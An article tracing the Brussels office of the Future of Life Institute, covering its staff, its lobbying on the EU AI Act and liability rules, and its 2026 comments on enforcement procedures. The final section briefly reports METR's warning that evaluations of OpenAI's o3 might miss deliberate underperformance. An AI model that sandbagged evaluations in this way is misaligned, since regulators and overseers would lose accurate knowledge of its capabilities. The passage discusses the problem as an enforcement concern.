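# The Future of Life Institute's Brussels office: founding, staff and declared lobbying

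## From open letters to a Brussels office, 2020 to 2021

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technologies, chiefly artificial intelligence (AI). It makes grants, runs public campaigns and advises governments. According to FLI's *Our history*, its board members founded it in May 2014 and held a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The five founders, who still make up the board listed on FLI's *Our people*, are Meia Chita-Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn. Volunteers coordinated by Krakovna ran FLI at first, according to its *About us*.

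Since 2021, FLI has had a policy office in Brussels, where the main institutions of the European Union (EU) are based. The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, that same year. Before opening the office, FLI had been lobbying the Commission on AI from the United States.

### How an EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws. It often begins with a White Paper, a document that sets out options, and asks for public comments before drafting a law. Its proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and to the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. Parliament and Council each settle on their own amendments. Their negotiators then meet privately with the Commission in talks called trilogues. The law passes when both bodies approve the resulting text. The AI Act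 entered into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

A group that wants to change the wording therefore needs to see Commission officials while they draft, MEPs and their advisers while they amend, and the national governments, which take turns chairing the Council. A letter to the Commission reaches only the people who write the first version. The trilogues are especially hard to follow from a distance. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argued in *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) that they favour lobbyists with money and connections. Corporate interests accounted for 56 per cent of MEPs' meetings on AI between 2019 and 2022, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*. Under the guidelines of the EU Transparency Register, a public database of lobbyists, groups must also register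 before they can meet Commissioners or their private offices.

### The 2020 submissions

The Commission published its White Paper on AI on 19 February 2020. By then, FLI had organised the 2017 workshop that produced the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of principles for developing and governing AI, and had worked with the governments of France and Finland on a United Nations plan for digital cooperation.

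On 14 June 2020 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020), which had over 120 signatories according to *FLI June, 2020 Newsletter* (Kumar, 2020). Among them were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two of the best-known researchers in AI, and many professors at European universities. They supported the Commission's plan to regulate high-risk uses of AI and urged it to hold firm when companies, industry groups and think tanks pressed for weaker rules or played down the risks. They also wanted the law to suit the AI systems of the coming years as well as those of 2020, since they considered it easy to predict that the technology would advance, though hard to forecast how fast. The signatories proposed no particular legal measure and did not mention human extinction, although reducing that risk is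 a large part of FLI's work.

The specific measures are in the Future of Life Institute's *Additional Comments on the “White Paper”*, which lists a post office box in Allston, Massachusetts, as FLI's address. Several of FLI's ten recommendations concern what it called continual self-learning systems, products that keep learning after they are sold. A safety check before sale has limited value for such a product because its behaviour may later drift from what the inspectors approved. In one of FLI's two examples, a voice assistant may learn from all its users through one central model, which the manufacturer can monitor. In the other, a cleaning robot works offline for privacy reasons and learns the habits of a single office, so its manufacturer may have little idea what it has learned.

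FLI proposed requiring producers to resubmit these systems for assessment at intervals, with officials setting the next date each time. The interval would depend on factors such as how much new data the system was taking in, how far its surroundings differed from its training, and whether anyone was likely to manipulate it. For the offline robots, FLI tentatively suggested that auditors could inspect a random sample of units, or that customers could become responsible for having their machines checked. It acknowledged that both ideas needed more research.

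FLI wanted to restrict the "development risk defence", which frees a producer from liability if the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. It argued that experts already know self-learning systems can change in unforeseen ways, so a producer cannot plead ignorance when one does. It cited Finland and Luxembourg as countries without this defence, and accepted exceptions for cases where customers cut a system off from safety updates or deliberately train it to do harm. It also asked the Commission to settle whether stand-alone software counts as a product, since the EU's Product Liability Directive defined products as movable objects.

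FLI acknowledged that self-learning products were not yet common. The letter's signatories had expected AI to become "more general", but FLI did not name general-purpose AI in any of its ten recommendations. The term means models or systems that can do many different tasks and that developers can build into other products.

### Robert Atkinson's objection

On 7 July 2020 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, published a reply to the letter, *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (Atkinson, 2020). Atkinson called the signatories concern trolls, people who feign sympathy for a cause to undermine it. He wrote that they posed as advocates of AI while opposing its progress.

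Much of Atkinson's reply does not match what they had written in their letter. He told them that if they really thought AI was so dangerous, they should call on governments to stop funding university research on it. They had not asked for a halt or slowdown, and had called the problems of current systems "largely addressable" through proper governance. He also said they feared that AI would destroy jobs. They had raised that subject in only one question, about what to do with software agents that replace people at work, and had not predicted unemployment.

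Atkinson also thought it extremely unlikely that AI would come close to "intelligent" in the foreseeable future, and quoted the AI scientists Gary Marcus and Pedro Domingos on how little current systems understood. The signatories had written only of systems more capable and more general than those of 2020, without giving a date or mentioning human-level machines. Such systems soon appeared, and by February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory was describing ChatGPT and Dall-E as general-purpose systems with a wide variety of uses.

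Atkinson's argument about existing law has more force. He wrote that EU rules on product safety and liability already applied to most AI systems on the market, and that governments had needed no special law for mainframe computers. The signatories had only advised against assuming that existing structures would suffice. FLI's comments on the White Paper are a better answer, because the doubtful status of software and the development risk defence are both gaps in the laws he relied on. But a legislature can close such gaps by amending those laws, which Atkinson accepted it should do where needed, so the gaps alone do not prove the case for a new AI law.

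He also asked how anyone in 1995 could have written rules for social media, which did not yet exist, and saw no reason why governments could not act later. The signatories worried that laws set precedents and sometimes remain influential for longer than intended, so a law drafted around the systems of 2020 might be hard to change. FLI's proposal for repeated assessments partly answers Atkinson's objection, because inspectors who reassess a product periodically do not have to predict what it will become.

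Atkinson's last complaint was about tone. The signatories had warned the Commission about organisations "representing their own and others' interests" and presented themselves as experts who had spent years developing the core technologies. He had a point, since the published list includes philosophers, doctoral students and a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, and FLI was itself pressing for a policy. However, the signatories had accused only some of the other side of wanting weaker rules.

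### Two hires and a register entry

FLI began recruiting for Europe before it had seen the Commission's proposal. The *FLI March 2021 Newsletter* (Gilgallon, 2021), published on 7 April, advertised for a Director of European Policy to lead FLI's European work on AI and on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human intervention. FLI knew that a law was coming, since Kumar had told newsletter readers the previous summer that the Commission hoped to have one early in 2021. The Commission published the proposed AI Act on 21 April and opened a public consultation (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021, *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*). In the *FLI April 2021 Newsletter*, published on 13 May, Gilgallon wrote that the policy team would give feedback as soon as it could.

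Mark Brakel joined as Director of European Policy that month. The date comes from NEWS.am, which summarised a 2022 Politico article and put the opening of the Brussels office in mid-2021. FLI entered the Transparency Register on 24 June. It did not announce the new director, the office or the registration in the *FLI May 2021 Newsletter* or the *FLI June 2021 Newsletter*, whose main news was a $25 million grant programme.

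FLI's first feedback on the proposal, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), is dated 4 August and calls for a wider ban on manipulative AI. Risto Uuk, the second employee, had probably joined by the end of that month, since his post about the law on FLI's website, *The AI Act* (Uuk, 2021), is dated 27 August. His exact starting date is uncertain.

Brakel came from diplomacy. In an online question-and-answer session that he and Uuk held in January 2022, he said he had worked at the Dutch embassy in Iraq and on Middle East policy in The Hague. He had studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford, taken a master's degree at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, and studied Arabic in Beirut, Damascus and Tunis. According to AIDAQ's *Mark Brakel*, he also helped to develop an entrepreneurship programme for young Iraqis and stood for the Dutch Parliament. This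 was a reasonable background for his new post, which involved winning European support for a treaty on autonomous weapons as well as lobbying on AI. According to NEWS.am, he chose AI policy because he thought work in the field could be effective and too few people were doing it.

Uuk's first title at FLI was Policy Researcher. Before joining, he had done research for the Commission on trustworthy AI, supported research on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, and worked for the World Economic Forum on a project about AI and the economy. He has degrees from Tallinn University and the London School of Economics. He may have filled a vacancy that FLI had not tied to Europe. The notice of 7 April also sought a Policy Researcher, and its description of the work matches Uuk's later description of his own role almost word for word.

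### Why Europe

In September 2021, FLI explained its interest in the EU. Eryk (2021) wrote in *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* that the Commission was the first major regulator in the world to propose a law on AI, and that the resulting law would apply in 27 countries. Brakel and Uuk later named two priorities for Europe: reducing risks from increasingly powerful AI, including existential risks, and regulating autonomous weapons.

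Politico reported a gloomier motive in the same month. According to Biometric Update's *Threat of AI taking over hasn't gone anywhere*, which summarised the article, FLI's wealthy funders had made Europe their "plan B" after looking at the state of political leadership in the United States and the dominance of technology companies. Tallinn told Politico that humans were defenceless against a possible singularity, the hypothetical moment when machines slip out of human control. The summary is jocular, and "plan B" may be Biometric Update's own phrase.

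FLI kept working in Washington as it expanded into Europe, where a draft law was under consideration. It advertised the European post in the same notice as a job for a Policy Advocate to work on the US government, and in May 2021 it was still advising Congress on bills about research funding.

The office consisted of two employees, an address and an entry in the register, which allowed it to meet Commissioners. FLI had advertised the April posts as remote, and most of its staff have continued to work that way. In a later job notice, *AI Safety Investigator*, FLI called itself "largely virtual" and listed Brussels as one of four offices for a team of more than 25 people, who all met in person twice a year. The "EU team of two" was still the whole European staff on 8 February 2022, when Jones (2022), in *Special Newsletter*, advertised for a full-time EU Policy Analyst in Brussels.

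## A team of two, then three, during the AI Act negotiations, 2021 to 2023

Brakel and Uuk divided the work roughly into lobbying and research. Brakel, the former diplomat, led FLI's advocacy with the EU institutions and in national capitals. Uuk studied how the EU made AI policy, wrote papers, and ran a website and a newsletter about the AI Act. Uuk also briefed parliamentary staff, and Brakel co-wrote a position paper.

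In *AMA*, their question-and-answer thread of January 2022, Brakel and Uuk said their two priorities were the AI Act and the treaty on autonomous weapons. They worked on the Act mainly with the EU institutions, but approached national governments about the treaty because the EU has limited influence over security policy.

National governments also had a vote on the AI Act. The two had engaged with Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands, France and "a few other countries", and admitted that a team of their size could not cover many more. They also followed the Council presidency, which France held at the time and Czechia and Sweden would hold next. They hoped the EU Policy Analyst they were about to hire would let them do much more with national governments.

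One reader asked how likely the final law was to match the Commission's proposal, how many governments supported FLI's amendments, and which institution was most receptive. Brakel and Uuk replied in public only about their work with national governments and sent further answers privately, so it is not known how they rated their chances. They also declined to predict when AI would overtake humans, a subject they considered mostly outside their work.

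They thought the main bottleneck in EU policy was that very few people worked on the long-term risks of AI. Another reader asked whether the EU could matter without being an AI superpower. One of the two replied that the field was neglected and that he was far better placed to work on EU policy than on American or Chinese policy.

The pair tried to extend their reach by working with others. They coordinated an open letter in which German AI researchers asked for a stronger line on autonomous weapons in their new government's coalition agreement. They also backed a statement on the AI Act by European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups concerned mainly with discrimination and other present harms.

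### The third employee

The new analyst was probably Claudia Prettner. Jones had advertised a job studying how political changes in Brussels affected AI governance, with a first deadline of 20 February 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022) introduces Prettner as "EU Policy Representative". FLI had advertised a different title, so the match is uncertain, but her presence would explain the "three-member team" in NEWS.am's summary of a Politico article that month.

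According to the European Commission's *Claudia Prettner*, Prettner had spent seven years in the EU institutions as a legal and policy officer before advising Amnesty International on technology and human rights.

### Position papers and draft amendments

The office's first substantial product was the position paper of August 2021. According to FLI's *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, the institute prepared it in consultation with AI researchers and think tanks, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Eryk singled out three of its ten recommendations. FLI wanted to ban all AI manipulation that harms fundamental rights or seriously distorts people's decisions. It also wanted companies to consider effects on society as well as on individuals, and to assess all the risks of a system, whereas the Commission's proposal classified each system by a single use. Under that proposal,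 Eryk wrote, the law would cover an AI system when it graded students but not when it recommended biased teaching materials.

To keep the rules up to date, FLI also proposed letting a new European AI Board change the law "on its own and without restrictions". The *Literature note on Future of Life*, an unsigned commentary on a Utrecht website about digital ethics, says this gives one board too much power and that the paper lacks practical detail. The first criticism is serious, because an expert board with that power could rewrite obligations that Parliament and the Council had negotiated.

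FLI supplied more detail on 18 January 2022 in *Manipulation and the AI Act*. The Commission had proposed banning AI that uses "subliminal techniques" to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The paper recommended removing the reference to subliminal techniques and adding harm to society. Brakel later told Politico that the Commission's narrow wording would create loopholes.

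The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) sets the Commission's wording beside FLI's replacement and briefly justifies each change. An MEP's adviser could copy the text straight into an amendment. The paper proposes protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, a duty to disclose an AI system's conflicts of interest, and a single EU-wide "sandbox", a supervised scheme in which companies test new products. It also proposes making it easier for the Commission to add systems to the list of high-risk uses.

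FLI did not always draft carefully. Its version of the manipulation ban covers any system that significantly distorts a person's behaviour "or causes or is likely to cause" significant harm to people or society. Read literally, the first "or" would ban harmful systems that manipulate nobody. The justification states a narrower aim, to prohibit manipulation that causes significant harm.

FLI borrowed the word "significant" from Axel Voss, a German centre-right MEP who was drafting an opinion on the law for Parliament's legal affairs committee. But it rejected his suggestion that the ban should apply only to systems built "with the objective to" manipulate, because companies almost never have that purpose. As an example, it cited internal Facebook research from 2018, which found that automated recommendations accounted for 64 per cent of the times people joined extremist groups.

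### The website and newsletter

Uuk and his colleagues at FLI also set up artificialintelligenceact.eu, which has the text of the law, news and analysis. The Tech Policy Press page *Risto Uuk* describes the site as one of the top results in a search for the AI Act. FLI later added a tool that helps companies check whether the law applies to them.

A line at the foot of the site names FLI as its maintainer and gives FLI's Transparency Register number, though a visitor could take the site for an official one because of its address and its title, "EU Artificial Intelligence Act". The "About us" page lists Brakel and Uuk as contacts, including for questions about FLI's own recommendations on the law. It gives FLI's first European priority as promoting "the beneficial development of artificial intelligence", and it also mentions "large-scale, extreme risks". FLI was therefore not hiding its purpose,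 but it chose milder words for people looking up a law than Brakel and Uuk had used in their 2022 thread, where they spoke of existential risk.

Uuk's newsletter appears every two weeks and was running by April 2022, when FLI recommended it to its own subscribers. Its published readership figures date from after the negotiations: over 40,000 on the AI Act website, over 45,000 at Tech Policy Press, and over 50,000 in the Future of Life Institute's *Risto Uuk*. These are large numbers for a bulletin on one EU law; FLI's general newsletter has over 70,000. The figures do not measure how many officials or MEPs read it during the negotiations, and many later subscribers may work for companies that have to comply. FLI itself calls the newsletter "the go-to resource for EU policymakers".

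### How the office worked on general-purpose AI

FLI's most prominent campaign in these years was to bring general-purpose AI into the law. The Commission's proposal attached most duties to a system's intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, which suited large language models badly because they have no single purpose. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported that the draft under negotiation by then proposed exempting general-purpose systems altogether. Legal responsibility would then fall on the European companies that built products on these systems, not on the American or Chinese developers.

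FLI's March amendments would have reversed this by making the original developer responsible by default. The developer would have to meet the Act's Article 15 standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and comply with the other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible". It would also have to assess foreseeable misuse, tell customers about safety, check regularly for new risks and register the system in an EU database. Before the system went on sale, an outside body would check the developer's quality management and technical documentation. A company that substantially adapted the system would become responsible alongside the developer.

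FLI gave two main reasons. The first was that a flaw in one general-purpose system can spread to every product built on it, and FLI cited research that found anti-Muslim bias in one such system. The second was that small European companies would struggle to test a model they had not built, so a single assessment of the developer would cost less than hundreds of separate ones. The second argument was well chosen for legislators who worried about burdening business.

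FLI's proposed definition of a general-purpose system was less convincing. It covered any system that performs "generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or answering questions, and has multiple intended and unintended purposes. FLI gave the example of a program that detects both skin cancer and potholes, but did not say how many purposes would be enough. FLI published a working paper with a new definition that autumn.

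On 21 March 2022 Max Tegmark, FLI's president, spoke by video link at a European Parliament hearing on the Act. Jones called this FLI's debut at the Parliament. Tegmark asked for less than was in the written amendments. He focused on Article 15 and said that the draft was not "future proof enough".

Several other speakers agreed with him. Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, compared general-purpose AI with chemicals, whose makers remain responsible even when they do not know how customers will use them. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) said the law assumed one system with one type of risk and one user. Stuart Russell, who had signed FLI's 2020 letter, said many AI researchers found the exemption puzzling. He was also an external adviser to FLI, so his support was not independent. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two MEPs leading Parliament's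 work on the Act, wanted "as few exclusions as possible".

FLI was therefore one voice among several, and it acknowledged this in its amendments, noting that Voss had already suggested a version of its rule and linking to ALLAI's analysis. The AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the technology industry, also published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation were among the researchers behind it, and more than 50 people and organisations signed it.

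In May 2022 the French presidency proposed extending the Act to general-purpose systems. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reported the proposal under the heading "France backs major FLI position". According to Jones, developers would have to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain a risk management system. The first part of the proposal matches what Tegmark had requested in March. Jones did not mention the outside assessment that FLI had also wanted.

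The heading is a claim of agreement, which is easier to establish than influence. FLI had called for such a change since 2021, and France was among the countries that Brakel and Uuk had engaged. Just before the announcement, Uuk explained general-purpose AI at a workshop for parliamentary assistants that FLI held with Lilian Edwards of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. But those assistants worked for the Parliament, and the French proposal came from the Council. France may have acted for its own reasons or on the advice of others.

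Politico gave FLI more credit. According to NEWS.am's summary, it reported that FLI had influenced some of the most controversial parts of the Act over the previous year, and that Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it. The outcome was still undecided at that point, and three months later Corporate Europe Observatory found that technology companies had weakened the safety obligations and won exemptions for some of their main AI products.

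FLI remained active during the final negotiations. In July 2023 Brakel and Uuk (2023), in *FLI Position Paper*, cited warnings from leading AI researchers as a reason for a strong law. They argued that Europe's future in AI would be decided by investment in computing power, data and talent, not by regulation. The final Act contains rules for general-purpose AI, which Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, describe as a shift from reactive to proactive governance. In its biography of Uuk, FLI says he "contributed to shaping" these rules. The claim is modest and believable, but it again comes from FLI itself, and by 2023 the success of ChatGPT had given legislators a strong reason of their own to act.

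### Politico's profile and the office's critics

Politico's article of November 2022 was the closest public scrutiny the office received in this period. NEWS.am's summary of it includes comments from Kai Zenner, the adviser who worked on the AI Act for Voss. He called FLI's staff "rather pragmatic" and credited them with legal and technical expertise. He also found them "sometimes a bit too worried about technology", but said they raised many good points. Zenner knew the negotiations well, but he was not neutral, since Voss had made a similar proposal on general-purpose AI.

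Other people worried that FLI's concern with unlikely threats could distract from more pressing problems. Brakel answered that AI was already causing safety failures. He mentioned plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot, and the storming of the US Capitol, which he blamed on an algorithm trained to maximise engagement. He said the harms might get worse as systems became more powerful. The Capitol example is weak, since an algorithm was at most one cause among many.

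The office's lobbying papers are a better defence. In them, the office based its case for regulating general-purpose AI largely on bias, security and the position of small companies, and based its case against manipulation largely on concerns about social media and elections. In the 2022 thread, Brakel and Uuk said that work on present and future harms could go hand in hand, and that people in Brussels were generally receptive. In its amendments, FLI also cited AlgorithmWatch, a German group that investigates automated decisions, as an ally on transparency.

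AlgorithmWatch has since become a critic of FLI. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) names FLI among the influential organisations in AI policy and argues that cooperation breaks down once one side treats extinction risk as more important than any present harm. Renda's think tank, CEPS (2024), published a similar complaint that concentrating on superintelligence distracts from the harm AI already does. These objections apply more to FLI's priorities than to its proposals on the AI Act. A campaigner concerned only with present harms could have supported most of those proposals.

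Politico also reported unease about FLI's connections. Elon Musk, its best-known donor, had just bought Twitter and begun mass layoffs there, which could make lawmakers nervous about talking to a group he had funded. FLI also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has devoted much of its money to preventing human extinction. Suspicion of the movement has lasted. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to the movement. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

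The article also described FLI as playing on European fears of American and Chinese dominance in technology. That description has some basis. FLI repeatedly pointed out in its amendments that the developers of general-purpose AI were mostly American or Chinese, and in November 2022 Uuk published a paper on how European companies were falling behind them. The observation was largely accurate, and it also suited FLI's case for placing the duties on developers.

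### A new job on liability

By the time of the profile, the office had begun work on a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 to help people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible. Prettner wrote FLI's response that November, and MIT Technology Review quoted her on the directive. Her paper (Future of Life Institute, 2022) recommended strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems, so that victims would not have to prove that the company had done anything wrong. It also recommended that the directive cover immaterial harm, such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

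In November 2023, FLI narrowed the first demand. In its next paper on the directive, Fernandez (2023) kept strict liability only for general-purpose systems. For other high-risk systems, she proposed requiring companies to prove they were not at fault.

On 17 March 2023 FLI advertised for another full-time employee in Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Policy Advocate* (2023) opens with almost the same description as the 2022 analyst post, but the new employee would also pitch recommendations to policymakers, alone or with Brakel, by then FLI's Director of Policy. The advocate would first work on the AI Liability Directive. FLI preferred a law graduate with experience of the EU institutions, and expected the advocate to advise its American staff on which parts of the European liability work they could use. FLI did not say whether the advocate would replace Prettner or join her.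 Applications closed on 30 March, and FLI hoped to make an offer in late April.

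## Staff changes and the office's place in FLI's policy team, 2023 to 2026

FLI promoted Brakel from European director to Director of Policy between November 2022 and March 2023, when it advertised for a policy advocate in Brussels. He continued to lobby over the AI Act but now had to deal with other governments too. In *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit*, a Future of Life Institute Podcast episode about the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, he also discussed American regulation, global institutions and autonomous weapons.

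Brakel is now Global Director of Policy and, according to his biography on FLI's website, leads its advocacy worldwide. The longer title may not reflect a second promotion. According to a Singapore government website, he already led the team that advises governments in April 2025, when he was still Director of Policy.

Uuk rose from Policy Researcher to EU Research Lead and then to head of the European team. By August 2025, FLI was using the title Head of EU Policy and Research. It now calls him Head of European Policy and Research, but the change probably means little, since FLI used both titles in job advertisements that autumn. The title covers the work that he and Brakel had divided between them during the negotiations.

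According to the Future of Life Institute, Uuk is also a doctoral researcher at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and sits on an AI advisory board under Estonia's prime minister. He therefore advises one EU government while working for an organisation that lobbies the EU. He also told Jahangir (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026) that he had co-founded the K11 AI Safety Lab, which does academic research on governing AI.

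In October 2025 Uuk shared a call to ban the development of superintelligence until it is safe, which goes well beyond anything in the AI Act. In November he announced a journal article examining popular arguments against taking existential risk from AI seriously.

### Researchers and fellows

Of the people FLI hired for Europe in 2021 and 2022, only Brakel and Uuk remain. FLI's staff page in November 2026 did not list Claudia Prettner, who was probably the third employee, or Fernandez, who wrote FLI's November 2023 liability paper. Fernandez may have been the advocate FLI was looking for in March 2023, since the new employee was to work first on the AI Liability Directive. It is not known when either of them left.

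FLI also brought in people on six-month fellowships. Alexandra Tsalidis, who had studied law at Cambridge and bioethics at Harvard, joined in 2023 on a fellowship from the Talos Network, according to FLI's *Alexandra Tsalidis*. She probably started in the European team, because a later fellow, Annemieke Brouwer, joined that team through what appears to be the same programme. Tsalidis now works in FLI's US policy team on how American states can adopt and enforce AI safety policies.

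Brouwer trained in applied mathematics and policy analysis at Delft. FLI's page *Annemieke Brouwer* gives no starting date, but FLI uploaded her photograph in May 2024. She later became a technology specialist at the AI Office, where she worked on policy for the most advanced models and led its contacts with all 27 member states on AI safety and security. According to the Institute for Law & AI's page *Annemieke Brouwer*, she now manages programmes there, including research fellowships for its EU team.

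Bertuzzi's report on the AI Office's safety unit might lead critics to look for connections like her move from FLI to the regulator. But a six-month fellowship is a weak tie, and the AI Office had an obvious use for someone with technical training who had already studied European AI policy.

Tekla Emborg was FLI's EU Policy Researcher in 2025. According to FLI's *Tekla Emborg*, she studied European AI policies and how well they reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. She had degrees in EU law and philosophy from Groningen. While at FLI, she also held a summer fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, according to LawAI's *Tekla Emborg*. In March 2025, Emborg, Uuk and others published a paper on possible cooperation between the AI Office and its British counterpart, which FLI lists among its research. By November 2026, FLI's staff page no longer listed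 her.

Yannick Muehlhaeuser, another policy researcher, works on compute governance, the control of AI through the chips and data centres it needs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Yannick Muehlhaeuser*. He also works on ways to check whether countries keep to international AI agreements, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Yannick Mühlhäuser*. He studied in Germany but does not have a European job.

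### The wider policy team

In November 2026 FLI listed 40 staff, 23 of them under policy. Only two, Uuk and Eliška Andrš, a researcher who works on enforcement of the AI Act, had jobs clearly about the EU. FLI did not give a region for its two policy fellows, Ashima Singh and Éle Donegan, so the European team may be slightly larger. It is still about the size it was in January 2022.

The U.S. side of the policy team has more senior posts. Michael Kleinman is Head of U.S. Policy, Jason Van Beek is Chief Government Affairs Officer, and Dalia Hashad is Chief State Affairs Officer. Oliver Ritchie leads on the UK, Ann Deer on the United Nations, and Imane Bello and José Jaime Villalobos on other multilateral work. FLI also has a representative for Korea and an adviser on the Middle East. Other members of the team work on subjects such as national security, computing power and relations with labour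 groups.

Anna Hehir, the Head of Military AI Governance, is now responsible for autonomous weapons, one of the Brussels office's two priorities in 2022. This probably leaves Uuk's team freer to focus on AI regulation.

Besides Brussels, FLI has offices in Campbell in California, Washington and London. In three job advertisements from the second half of 2025, it named the head of the European team as the new employee's manager:

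| Advertised post | Application deadline | Annual pay | Closest match on the November 2026 staff page |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Investigator | 4 September 2025 | $90,000–150,000 | Sabina Nong, AI Safety Investigator |
| UK Policy Advocate | 7 November 2025 | £95,000–135,000 | Oliver Ritchie, UK Policy Lead |
| EU Policy Advocate/Lead | 30 November 2025 | €75,000–135,000 | Nobody with that title |

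Uuk's responsibilities therefore extend well beyond Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's *UK Policy Advocate* describes a 12-month consulting contract in London, advising the British government on a planned AI bill and building contacts in its foreign ministry and AI institute. The investigator would prepare the AI Safety Index, FLI's twice-yearly ranking of AI companies on safety, and look into accidents and company practices. According to FLI, the investigator could live anywhere but had to be willing to travel to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would work closely with Max Tegmark, then FLI's president.

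FLI did not explain why it placed the investigator under its European head. One likely reason is that the AI Office supervises some of the companies that FLI ranks, so the investigator's research could also be useful in Brussels. The advertisements date from 2025, and FLI may have changed its reporting lines since.

### From amendments to enforcement

After the EU passed the AI Act, the office stopped seeking amendments and turned to how the Commission would supervise the companies the Act covers. In its July 2023 paper, the Future of Life Institute (2023) had asked for a new EU agency, an AI Office, to coordinate enforcement between member states. It wanted the agency to consult civil society when discussing the release of more advanced systems with developers.

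In March 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Manifesto for the 2024-2029 European Commission* asked the next Commission to give the AI Office enough resources and called for a "rebooting" of the AI Liability Directive. The Commission instead withdrew the proposed directive, for which FLI had recruited an advocate in 2023.

That November, FLI commented on the rules for the scientific panel of independent experts that helps the Commission enforce the Act (*Feedback on the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts Implementing Regulation*, 2024). This work was more technical than the earlier campaign over general-purpose AI, and fewer outsiders were likely to notice it. Uuk also continued to argue in public, writing an article with Laura Caroli in July 2025 that urged the Commission not to delay the rules for general-purpose AI. The rules took effect the following month, though the Commission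 could not yet enforce them.

### The November 2025 vacancy

On 13 November 2025 Uuk announced that FLI was hiring an EU Policy Advocate/Lead. FLI said the new employee would lead its research and enforcement work on general-purpose AI under EU law. The job included legal research, building relationships with other civil society groups, and explaining the AI Office's work to people outside Brussels. FLI also wanted the new employee to "support the capacity" of the AI Office, which is an unusual task for a lobbyist but fits FLI's earlier request for more resources.

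Candidates needed a master's degree in law or a related subject, and FLI wanted strong experience of enforcing EU law. For the 2023 post, it had only preferred a law graduate. The new post was open to people with from two to more than ten years' experience, which helps to explain the wide salary range. FLI strongly preferred someone based in Brussels but would accept someone who travelled there regularly from elsewhere in the EU.

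It is unclear whether FLI filled the post. The November 2026 staff page listed no EU Policy Advocate or EU Policy Lead. The person most likely to have filled it is Andrš, whose profile FLI had put online by April 2026. She has law degrees from Cambridge and Oxford and had been an adviser at the Czech Supreme Court and a trainee at the European Parliament and at noyb, a digital rights group. According to FLI's *Eliška Andrš*, she had also held a summer fellowship at the Institute for Law & AI, as Emborg had.

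Her subject, qualifications and apparent arrival date fit the post FLI had advertised, but her title is Policy Researcher, and the advert was for someone to lead the work. FLI may have appointed her at a lower level, or hired her separately and left the senior post empty.

### FLI's comments on the enforcement rules

On 12 March 2026, the Commission published draft rules for investigating developers of general-purpose AI and evaluating their models. It accepted comments until 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The next day, FLI published its response, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, under Uuk's name.

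Uuk supported much of the draft. The Act mentions access to a model through its programming interface and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the draft, the Commission could also demand the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) and any access the developer gives its own employees. The Commission could order the developer to switch off logs that might reveal how officials were testing the model. Uuk argued that outside testing alone could miss serious risks. He cited METR, an independent evaluator, which had warned that its tests of OpenAI's o3 model might not detect deliberate underperformance.

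He then made seven recommendations. The longest concerns the outside experts whom the Commission may appoint to do evaluations. Under the draft, the Commission would consider their business links over the previous 12 months. Uuk wanted to ban all current ties to developers, including research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards. He also wanted experts to publish their interests from the past three years, and to be barred from working for a developer for a year after their appointment.

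Until August 2028, however, Uuk would have ignored past ties to developers, because few people outside the companies have the necessary skills. His rule on past employment would therefore be weaker than the Commission's for the first two years of enforcement, and an engineer could leave a company one month and evaluate its model the next. The year-long ban on returning to the industry might also discourage the engineers he hoped to attract. He proposed no similar restrictions on ties to advocacy groups or their donors, which FLI's critics could reasonably question.

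Several other recommendations would make it harder for companies to obstruct investigations. Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to impose emergency restrictions both before and after opening a case, including on models already on sale. He asked for longer evaluations of riskier models and for access to versions without safety measures, since these can hide a model's capabilities. He also wanted to protect the identity of businesses that complain about the developer of a model they use, because the developer could retaliate by raising prices or cutting off access.

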